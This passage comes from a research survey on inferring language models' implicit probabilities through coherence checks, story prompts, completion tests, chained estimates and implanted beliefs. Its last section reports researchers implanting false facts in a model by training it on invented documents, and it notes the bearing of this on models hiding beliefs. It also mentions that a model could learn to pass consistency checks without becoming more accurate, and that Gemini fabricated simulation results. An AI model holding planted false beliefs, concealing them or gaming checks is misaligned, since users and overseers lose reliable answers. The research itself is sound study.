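The betting measure comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). It assumes a market maker who opens at the forecaster's probability and changes the price as people trade. If prices were fixed, a trader could make the forecaster's sure loss as large as they liked by buying more tickets, so the size of the loss wouldn't show how inconsistent the forecasts were. A trader who moves the price from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The *arbitrage metric*, V, is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by moving the prices of the linked events.

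If the forecaster gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, the metric is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.010. For 0.6 and 0.6, both square roots are √0.24 = 0.490, and V is about 0.041. In this second case, the trader does best by lowering both prices to 0.5. The trader loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on the event that happens and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the one that doesn't, for a profit of 0.041 whichever event happens.

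The metric is stricter for probabilities near 0 or 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as do answers of 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair has a higher V of 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01. The answers about the rate cut and house prices have a V of 0.012, so they narrowly fail.

The trader moves the market to the nearest coherent set of prices. Whatever happens, these prices have a better total log score than the original answers, by exactly V. An individual price can still score worse than the answer it replaced. If the bank cuts, for example, the original 0.45 was a better forecast of the cut than the repaired 0.41.

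Paleka and colleagues' second metric, called *frequentist*, compares each violation with the random error of a forecaster who estimates probabilities by simulating the world a limited number of times.

### Coherence and forecasting accuracy

Paleka and colleagues studied whether coherence could indicate a forecaster's accuracy before the outcomes are known. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined the questions into linked sets, such as two events and their conjunction, and a model then checked the sets and removed those with the wrong logical form. There were 500 sets for each of ten coherence rules.

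The team tested 15 forecasters built from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, most of them both with and without written reasoning. They asked the model each question separately. The table gives the ten rules and the correlation between a forecaster's average violation (V) and its Brier score. A positive number means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The correlations exclude forecasters that scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

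| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | the larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
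| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best. Negation, the simplest check, predicted it fairly well on one set of questions, but on the other its correlation with accuracy was in the wrong direction. Some of these correlations could be luck because there were so few forecasters, but those for the conditional checks were about 0.7 or more on both sets of questions and with both metrics.

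Part of the relationship arises because better models tend to do better on all tasks. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten consistency checks combined. Reasoning models also gave incoherent answers, with o1-mini failing 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites and 52% on questions from the news.

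The prompt for all these questions openly requested a forecast. It described the model as "an informed and well-calibrated forecaster" and asked for a probability. Two tests from 2026, described below, measured coherence in newer models but did not repeat the comparison with forecasting accuracy.

### Why repairing incoherence did not reliably help

If incoherent forecasters are less accurate, making their answers coherent might improve those answers. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called *ArbitrageForecaster*. It prompts a model with the original question and some linked ones, finds the nearest coherent set of answers, and returns that set's answer to the original question. They ran it on GPT-4o mini, applying this repair up to four times. The table shows the results on news questions after four repairs.

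| Rule used for the repair | Checks of that rule failed, before and after | Conditional checks failed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 98% | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 87% | 0.173 |

The repairs made the forecasts follow the chosen rule more closely, but did not reliably improve accuracy or coherence on other rules. Repairing negation made the forecasts worse, perhaps because GPT-4o mini answered the negated questions less well than the originals, and the repair in effect averages the two answers. The paraphrase and expected-evidence versions had slightly better Brier scores, which could be the ordinary benefit of averaging several noisy answers. The expected-evidence version also reduced the average violation across all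 ten checks from 0.030 to 0.017, but it still failed most of the conditional checks.

These results are compatible with the guarantee because a repair improves the total score of the whole set, but not necessarily the score of the one number that ArbitrageForecaster keeps from it. The program's answers can also remain incoherent. If a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording, repairing neighboring pairs gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ.

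Cost limited the experiment. Using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question, and four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o mini. Paleka and colleagues expected that it would be harder for a model to satisfy many rules at once without a consistent picture of the world, but they did not test this. They also warned that a model trained to pass the checks could learn to do so without becoming more accurate.

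### Coherent but wrong

A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes seven of the ten checks. For instance, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 satisfies negation, and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 satisfies expected evidence. The forecaster fails only the "but" check and the two conditional checks, one of which would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5. On the news questions, these three checks correlated most strongly with accuracy. They may be useful partly because a forecaster cannot pass them by always answering near 0.5.

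Passing all ten would not prove much about accuracy either, because a coherent set of answers could describe a world other than ours. If someone lists 1,000 possible futures and defines the probability of each event as the share of those futures in which it happens, the probabilities will automatically obey every rule. But the futures could all be plots for a novel about a country with 30% inflation, whose central bank has sworn never to cut rates. The probability of a cut would then be zero, which is consistent with the other probabilities but useless as a forecast for a real country.

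Incoherence can expose poor calibration even when no outcomes are known. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. In 100 of them, the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The other 60 were biomedical research questions. Li and colleagues asked about each label separately. Since one label in three is correct, the probabilities should average 1/3, but those from Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, averaged 0.38. Jev was therefore too ready to accept a label as correct on these items.

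### How the method of reading a probability affects coherence

Li and colleagues also compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" and by asking the model to write its probabilities down. They asked whether each label was correct and, separately, whether it was not correct.

Jev's answers for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. Random variation between identical requests would account for only about 0.013 of this. The average gap was 0.122 for Qwen's written probabilities and 0.293 for its token probabilities, which favored "no" for both statements in 196 of 480 pairs.

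On average, Qwen's token probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to less than 1, while its written probabilities added up to more than 1. Some of the incoherence must therefore come from how the researcher obtains the probabilities rather than from the model's beliefs. Qwen answered without written reasoning in this test, so the gaps might be smaller if it reasoned first. Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement were almost perfectly consistent.

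These questions were about texts rather than the future, so they are a useful addition to the forecasting tests. But they still required a yes-or-no judgement on an explicit statement, and often a probability as well.

### One conversation or several

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested whether models are more coherent when they can see their earlier answers. It used ten scenarios for each of three rules: negation, agreement between two wordings of the same event, and the ordering of six thresholds. With each question in a separate chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B broke the rules in more than half the scenarios in almost every comparison. Gemini, for example, gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the same questions came one after another in a single chat,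 violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

The figures for separate chats probably overstate the problem. The test counted any violation, however small, and drew answers at a temperature of 0.7, so random variation alone would produce some failures. At least one pair of questions treated as equivalent also differed slightly, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. These factors don't as easily explain why the probabilities of a blockade and of no blockade added up to 123%.

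Consistent answers within a single chat are good for users but less helpful for recovering an implicit probability. A model that has just given an event a 35% chance can subtract that from 100% when asked how likely the event is not to happen, so its second answer adds little information. Answers from separate chats are less consistent but closer to independent measurements, and the spread between them shows how much the probability depends on the question.

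Even within one conversation, a model may be consistent only about what it has written down. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), models secretly chose one of ten numbers or things and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy what the model had chosen. GPT-4o's reply changed in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with things, though its yes-or-no answers did not contradict one another. Nearly every conversation with every model included at least one change. The choice drifted unless the researchers wrote it into the conversation. An unstated probability may be similarly unstable, but the experiment did not test this.

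When a model answers a question repeatedly in one reply, its probabilities should not change on average, because its own answers contain no new information about the world. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer a multiple-choice question many times in a single reply and tracked its token probabilities. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five answers from independent runs into the prompt removed most of the drift. The martingale property requires stable averages, but averages can be stable without it, and the final probabilities can still be inaccurate.

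### Updating on evidence

Coherence also governs how probabilities should change with new evidence. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If two hypotheses start out equally likely and the evidence is three times as probable under the first, the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of the first, which is a probability of 75%.

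*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models update as the theorem requires, using ordinary sentences that never mention probability. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favorite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers measured the probability a model gave each author's name before and after this sentence, and the probability it gave the sentence after each name. Under Bayes' theorem, the probabilities of the sentence determine how the relative probability of the two names should change.

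Over 6,460 combinations, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in log odds rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. But every model changed its probabilities too little. The Qwen model's changes averaged about 48% of the predicted size, so evidence that should have moved a probability from 50% to 75% would have moved it only to about 63%. Noise in the measured likelihoods could also make the changes look too small, and Imran and colleagues suspect that the low probability of their evidence sentences contributed.

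The study covered only base models with up to 14 billion parameters. The probabilities it measured also describe what people are likely to write about their favorite authors, and Imran and colleagues caution that such probabilities may not guide a model's actions. Still, the study shows that a researcher can test a model's coherence without asking it for a forecast or even a judgement.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* instead tested updating by giving models explicit probabilities and asking for the updated ones. The tests used fictional proteins with known distributions of properties. After one measurement, the correct probability for the leading protein was 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3% without written reasoning and exactly 96.7% with it. In a harder test with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose simulation as the method but couldn't run one, so it made up the results and put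 85% on a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run code, its answers were close to correct.

Current models with reasoning and tools can apply Bayes' theorem very well when they have all the numbers. But this skill at calculation does not show that their everyday answers come from probabilities that they update in the same way.

### Neighborhoods of facts

Answers to plain factual questions contain no probabilities, but they can still be consistent or inconsistent with one another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, used this consistency to find facts that a model holds only weakly. They collected 2,000 facts and wrote about eight related questions for each, on its prerequisites, its implications and the same theme. Their *neighbor-consistency* score is the share of correct answers to the main question, multiplied by the geometric mean of the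 shares for the related questions. If a model always answers the main question correctly and answers four related ones correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, its score is 1 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/4) = 0.77.

Sampling frequency alone could not identify the facts that the model held weakly. Qwen3-30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts. When asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, for example, it always named Marcelo Viana, but it switched to Jacob Palis after other speakers in the conversation agreed on that answer. Across the 995 questions, misleading context of this kind reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

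When given misleading context, models answered more accurately on facts with high neighbor-consistency scores. The main experiments used a single piece of misleading context and compared the top and bottom 35% of these consistently answered facts, ranked by score. When the misleading context came from other speakers, Qwen3's accuracy was 82% on the high-scoring facts and 71% on the low-scoring ones. For the version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, accuracy was 88% and 77%. The gap did not shrink consistently as Qwen2.5 models grew from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

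The score measures the model's resistance to misleading context, which may partly reflect how familiar the model is with a subject. It is not a probability, and computing it requires the correct answers. The experiment cannot show whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones, because the model had already answered all the selected questions correctly.

Logically linked facts allow a stricter test that needs no answer key. Suppose a model always says that St Louis hosted the 1904 Olympics but, in separate conversations, always says that the host state was Illinois. The answers contradict each other, since St Louis is in Missouri, but the underlying beliefs may be coherent. The model might give St Louis 40%, Chicago 35% and Peoria 25%. St Louis is then the most likely city, but Illinois is the most likely state at 60%, so a model that always gives its best guess would contradict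 itself in this way.

If the model's beliefs are coherent and it always gives its best guess, the contradiction means that its answer confidence for St Louis is at most 50%, even though it gave that answer every time and neither question mentioned probability. If it assigned St Louis more than 50%, it would also have to assign Missouri more than 50%, and would have named Missouri as the state.

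## Probabilities implied by stories, completions and estimates

The mismatch between St Louis and Illinois put only an upper limit on a probability, but an answer that contains a number or describes how something turned out can yield an exact figure. An *implied quantity* is a number, price or detail in an answer from which a researcher can infer a probability. The researcher assumes the answer x is a known function of the probability, x = f(p), and solves for p.

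### Working back from a number

Suppose a shop owner asks a model what insurance premium would just cover the risk of an $8,000 flood loss next year, and the model answers $240. A break-even premium equals the probability times the loss, so the implied probability is 240 ÷ 8,000 = 3%. But real insurers charge more than the expected loss. If the model's answer includes such a margin, say 50%, then 240 = 1.5 × p × 8,000, and the implied probability is 2%.

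The $240 alone doesn't show which is right. The researcher can estimate the margin by asking the model for the premium on a risk with a stated probability. If the model charges $120 to cover a 1% chance of losing $8,000, which has an expected cost of $80, it probably adds 50%. This helps only if the model uses the same margin for both risks.

The researcher can also ask for the same quantity many times. If a model predicts next year's inflation in 100 fresh contexts and 37 of its figures exceed 3%, the implied probability of inflation above 3% is 0.37, give or take about 0.05 for sampling error. This assumes that the spread of the figures matches the model's uncertainty. Suppose its belief about inflation is a normal distribution with a mean of 2.8% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which puts 37% of the probability above 3%. If it stays close to its central estimate each time, so that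 its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, about 2% of them will exceed 3%. Asking for a possible future, such as a story, might produce more varied answers than asking for a best estimate.

### Stories set in the future

*Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) tested such stories on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. The models' training data then ended in September 2021, so Pham and Cunningham could ask about events of 2022 whose outcomes they already knew. A direct prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked which was most likely to win. A story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Pham and Cunningham ran each prompt 100 times. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the actual winner.

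| Award | Winner | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actress | Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture | *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

GPT-3.5 did less well. Its stories usually gave the awards to Smith and DeBose, but named Kotsur only twice and *CODA* never.

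The direct prompt was a weak baseline because GPT-4 often declined to choose or named several nominees, and it gave no economic forecasts when asked directly. Part of the stories' advantage was that they produced an answer. For best actor, GPT-4 named a single nominee in only 26 of the direct runs, and 19 of those (73%) named Smith, which is much closer to the 97% in the stories than the table suggests. For best actress, though, the stories changed the favorite from Kristen Stewart to Chastain. Stewart led 26 to 13 in the direct runs, while Chastain led 42 to 24 in the stories.

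For the economy, Pham and Cunningham had the models write a speech in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, recited the inflation and unemployment rates for each month from September 2021 to August 2022. GPT-4's inflation figures for October 2021 mostly fell between 2.5% and 6.25%. Its range included the inflation expected by American households in a University of Michigan survey every month, but actual inflation was among the outliers in eight of the twelve months. GPT-4 did better on unemployment, where its median followed the real decline and its range included the true rate every month.

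Two variations of the prompt suggest that the figures reflected more than the model's implicit economic forecast. When an unnamed economics professor, rather than Powell, recited the rates, most of the inflation figures missed both the survey and the real numbers. When the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and an embargo on Russian oil and gas, GPT-4's median inflation figures were slightly lower, although actual inflation was already higher than the model had predicted.

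Five awards, two of which went to the same film, are also very little evidence, no matter how often the researchers repeat each prompt. Pham and Cunningham chose the Oscars partly because they expected the method to work there.

### Forecast or memory

The results would mean little if GPT-4's training data had covered the ceremony. *Temporal leakage* occurs when a model appears to forecast an event whose outcome was already in its training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) treats a question as free of leakage only if it resolves after the model's training cutoff.

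Pham and Cunningham checked for leakage by repeating the experiments in May 2024, when the models' training data included 2022. GPT-4's accuracy rose, in many cases to 100%. They concluded that the 2023 answers had been real predictions, since a model that knew the results would have done better. This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not know all the results in 2023, especially *CODA*'s. It doesn't rule out partial leakage, because a few stray articles could have tilted the stories toward Smith or DeBose without making the model certain. GPT-3.5 was a further control, but GPT-4 is larger and might remember more from the same few articles.

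Later work gives reasons to distrust stated cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that the reported and effective cutoffs of modern models differ. It describes a model trained on historical text up to 1930 that could still name the American president of 1936. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that leaked text can affect a forecast because training data often contain both the original news and later articles about what followed, so the model learns the two together.

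Telling a model to forget what happened after a certain date doesn't solve the problem because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably identify when a fact became available. A cleaner approach is to train models only on text from before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models with yearly cutoffs, and He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a family that can follow chat instructions. They describe their models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what is predictable without leakage. Small models with strict cutoffs may forecast badly because they are small, so if the story method failed on one of them, that would not show that GPT-4's answers came from memorized outcomes.

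The other solution is to ask about events that happen after the models' training ends. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) did this with 334 Metaculus questions and twelve models. Every model received summaries of recent news. In the direct prompt, Lu told the model to forecast as a superforecaster. In the story prompt, Lu asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event. Lu took the median of five predictions for each question. The table gives Brier scores for six of the models.

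| Model | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Stories gave worse forecasts for eleven of the twelve models, and the improvement for the other, Qwen3-235B, was well within the margin of error. In case the news summaries had leaked outcomes, Lu repeated the test on 130 later questions with articles collected on the day each question opened. On these questions, stories gave worse forecasts for ten of the twelve models.

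Lu's test is much stronger evidence than the Oscars because it covers far more events and has a proper baseline. Much of the original advantage therefore probably came from the weakness of the direct prompt. But the methods differ, because Pham and Cunningham counted how often an outcome occurred in 100 stories, whereas Lu took a probability from each script. Lu also told the models that the two experts are never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the experts regretted a bad forecast. This instruction could have distorted the probabilities, though not always toward overconfidence, since in the scripts the two Claude models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

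### Belief and storytelling convention

Even a model with no leaked data and accurate beliefs could write stories with misleading frequencies. Crime novelists know that murder is rare, but they write about it often because their plots need a crime. A language model has learned to write from such books, so if 30 of its 100 stories about an English village contain a murder, it doesn't follow that the model gives a real village a 30% chance of one.

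The distortion is easiest to describe in odds. Suppose that a model is k times as ready to write a story in which an event happens as an equally probable story in which it doesn't. Then

odds in the stories = k × odds the model believes

In 40 of the 100 stories about a family renewing its mortgage, the bank had cut its rate, so the odds of a cut in the stories are 2 to 3. If k is 1, the implied probability of a cut is 40%. If the stories overrepresent happy endings and k is 2, the implied odds are 1 to 3, or 25%. If they overrepresent hardship and k is ½, the implied odds are 4 to 3, or 57%.

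A researcher could estimate k from events whose real frequency is known, but the k for murders is a poor guide to the k for mortgages. Changes between two sets of stories are more informative than the level in one. Suppose the researcher adds a news report about rising unemployment to the prompt, and the share of stories with a cut rises from 40% to 50%. The odds in the stories have risen by half, from 2:3 to 1:1, and the model's implicit odds have risen by the same factor whatever the value of k, as long as the news doesn't change what makes a good story.

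### The patients that models invent

Health statistics record who gets each disease, so they can be used to measure the distortion in medical teaching cases written by models. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 15,000 short cases about 15 heart and vascular conditions. Men made up 90% of GPT-4's heart-failure patients, compared with about 50% of real ones. GPT-4o was closer to the real proportions overall, but 93% of its heart-attack patients were men, compared with about 61% in the United States.

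The temperature of 0.7 explains little of this. If a single token determined the patient's sex and the model gave "man" a probability of 61%, sampling at that temperature would raise the share of men only to about 65%. A tendency to pick the more typical patient could explain much more, since a model that always did so would make every patient a man, even if it correctly estimated the share of men at 61%.

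The same pattern appears in other countries' data and in newer models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models. Men made up 42% of real hypertension patients but 79% of those invented by Ernie, the model that over-represented men most. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) used o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to generate 36,000 American cases of 18 conditions. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. An earlier study with similar prompts found an excess of 15 points for GPT-4.

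DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests a cause. In a sample of 20 cases, Docking and colleagues found that the model chose patients by recalling that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without using any figures. This confuses the rate of a disease within a group with the group's share of all patients. If a disease is three times as common in a group that makes up 13% of the population as in everyone else, the group's share of patients is 0.13 × 3 ÷ (0.13 × 3 + 0.87) = 31%, but a model that always picks the highest-risk group will put every patient in it. A similar confusion may explain a result for the lung disease sarcoidosis in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), where 69% of the patients that a small OLMo model invented were Black, compared with about 38% in American studies.

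*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared 28,800 simulated mental-health responses from four models with an American health survey and found that the simulated responses did not resemble any real population. Asking for more patients doesn't turn a set of typical cases into a realistic population. Docking and colleagues suggest telling models to follow the real statistics, or showing them the cases they have already written. Either might produce more realistic teaching material, but a model that sees its earlier patients no longer gives independent answers.

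### Completions with known odds

A model that invents too many male patients may have learned the wrong sex ratio for the disease, or it may have learned the right one but write stories that don't reflect it. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, largely removed this ambiguity by giving the model the information needed to work out the odds in its prompt. Their *completion tests* give a model a text that stops just before an outcome, such as the total of a throw of two fair dice, and compare the token probabilities of the possible outcomes with the true odds. A matching multiple-choice question tests whether the model can work out the odds when asked.

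Ten open models with 14 to 235 billion parameters were tested on about 1,300 scenarios involving dice, coins, arbitrary choices and health statistics. The models usually answered the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their completions often favored an outcome other than the most likely one.

In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was given a prompt in which 18% of a hospital's staff worked in surgical wards. Burnout affected 8% of those staff and 16% of the others, while anxiety affected 13% and 10%. A staff member called Sam therefore had a 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6% chance of burnout and a 10.5% chance of anxiety. Asked for Sam's chance of anxiety, the model assigned 99.96% probability to the correct option, 11%. But when completing a sentence about what Sam was most likely to suffer from, it assigned 99% to "anxiety". It then wrote out the calculation and got both percentages right,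 but still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

The model had to complete the sentence with the most likely condition, so even a correct model should have put nearly all its probability on one word. The error was in which word got the 99%. Mondal and colleagues allow for this in their main comparison by checking only whether the most likely outcome gets the highest probability, which should be true whether a model gives its best guess or answers in proportion to the odds. The comparison is still imperfect because the multiple-choice question was only about anxiety and didn't require the model to compare conditions.

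Irrelevant details affected other completions. Llama's probabilities for a single roll of a fair die were nearly equal, but became uneven when the text mentioned an earlier roll. When a text described options A and B as equally likely, Llama gave A 72% and Google's Gemma 3 27B gave it 99%, which would imply near certainty if token probabilities were read as beliefs. With six equally likely options, each should get 17%, but Gemma gave A 79%. Mistral Small gave "Left" a higher probability than "Right" whichever came first.

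The models had to name the outcome without reasoning first, and Llama's later arithmetic suggests that some of them would have done better if they had calculated first. The tests are most relevant to text that a model writes without calculating, which includes most incidental details in stories.

### Chains of estimates

A model's estimate depends on both the information in the question and the model's *prior*, the probabilities it assigned before receiving that information. For example, its estimate of how long a 70-year-old man will live depends on his age and its prior for human lifespans. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to isolate the prior by linking many such questions in a chain.

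They gave GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then asked again with a new age, drawn at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each at a temperature of 1. The starting age gradually stops affecting the answers, and if the model's answers are random draws from its updated beliefs, the distribution of final answers approaches its prior. Statisticians call this procedure *Gibbs sampling*.

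A simplified case shows why. The model in this case assigns a 30% probability to a man living to exactly 60 and a 70% probability to him living to exactly 80. If the man is over 60, it answers 80. If he is 60 or younger, the two lifespans have weights of 0.3 ÷ 60 and 0.7 ÷ 80, because a longer life spreads the chance of meeting him over more ages. The model therefore answers 60 with a probability of 36%. After an answer of 60, the next age is always 60 or less, so the chance of another 60 is 36%. After an answer of 80, the next age is 60 or less three-quarters of the time, so the chance of a 60 is three-quarters of 36%, or 27%. The chain settles when the share of 60s stops changing. This happens at the prior of 30%, because 0.3 × 36% + 0.7 × 27% = 30%.

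If the same model always gave its best guess, it would answer 80 every time, and the chain would make the model look certain. Chaining the questions therefore has the same problem as sampling frequencies.

GPT-4's chains produced plausible distributions for lifespans, film revenues, cake baking times and other everyday quantities. Their peaks matched those from experiments with people, although Zhu and Griffiths could only compare them by eye with published graphs of the human results. They also tested the distribution recovered from questions about causes and effects by using it to predict GPT-4's other judgements of that kind. Its predictions were only slightly better than those made by assuming that all values were equally likely. The correlation was 0.86 instead of 0.85 for causes that produce an effect, and 0.79 instead of 0.72 for causes that prevent one.

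They also applied the method to events with no track record. To date the first Mars colony, for example, they gave GPT-4 a year for a Moon colony and asked when a Mars colony would follow, then repeated the question with a Moon date drawn at random between 2024 and the answer. The median was 2050 for a Mars colony, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2042 for superhuman AI. Read as implied probabilities, these medians give each event a 50% chance of happening by that year. But the random draw assumes that the Moon colony is equally likely to come in any year before the Mars colony, and there is no evidence that GPT-4's answers reflect this assumption. If they don't, the chain may not settle on the model's prior. Asking for a year also excludes the possibility that the event never happens.

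In each round of the coin experiment, GPT-4 saw the number of heads in ten tosses and predicted the number in 100 more, and the researchers used its prediction to simulate the next ten. The chains ended mostly near 0% or 100% heads, but this is not evidence that GPT-4 believes most coins always land on the same side. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) explains the result by the procedure itself. If the model just repeats the proportion it sees, it predicts 70 heads after 7 out of 10. The next ten tosses might give 8 heads, the next 9, and so on. Once a sample has 10 heads or none, the proportion can never change again, so every chain eventually ends at one of these extremes. A chain that starts from 7 heads ends at all heads 70% of the time.

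Cui and Yu proposed testing whether chains started from different values end in the same distribution. GPT-4o mini failed on coins, and its results depended on the starting value as the formula predicts. Two Claude models passed, and their answers centered on 50% heads. All the models they tried passed on lifespans. Failing the test shows that the chain has not recovered a prior. Passing is weaker evidence that it has, because the imaginary model that always answers 80 would pass from any starting age, although its actual probability for 80 is only 70%.

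### Implanting a known belief

In most of these experiments, nobody knows what the model believes, so it is hard to tell whether an indirect question has revealed it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead gave a model a false belief and looked for the belief's effects in answers that never mentioned it. This technique is also relevant to whether models can hide what they believe.

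Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible recent events, while others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: a persuasive instruction in the prompt, an edit to the parameters that seem to store a fact, and further training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with ordinary web pages.

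One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model's tasks for this claim included writing software for a smart oven, answering a causal question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and making a *Fermi estimate* (a rough calculation from a series of guesses) of a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that believes the claim should give a higher estimate. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the true fact or the false claim.

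The instruction and the invented documents both changed all three kinds of answer, though less reliably when the false fact was absurd. Editing the parameters mostly failed. When another model argued against the false fact for four turns, the model that had only received an instruction often gave it up, while the model trained on documents usually defended it.

This is the best evidence in this group that estimates and practical tasks can reveal a belief that the question doesn't mention. However, the result is the share of answers that fit the false fact, not a probability. A model that was 60% sure of 450°F might still use it in every recipe, which would make the share 100%. The share also leaves out answers that the judge found ambiguous. If four answers out of ten fit the false fact, one fits the true fact and five are unclear, the share is 80%. Even the original model gave many answers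 that fit the false versions of events after its training cutoff, because the real events had been surprising. To test implied probabilities this way, a researcher would need to implant a known degree of belief, such as 70%, and check whether the estimates implied the same probability.

The answers also depended on the task. The model trained to believe in the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it.

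## Probabilities implied by bets and decisions

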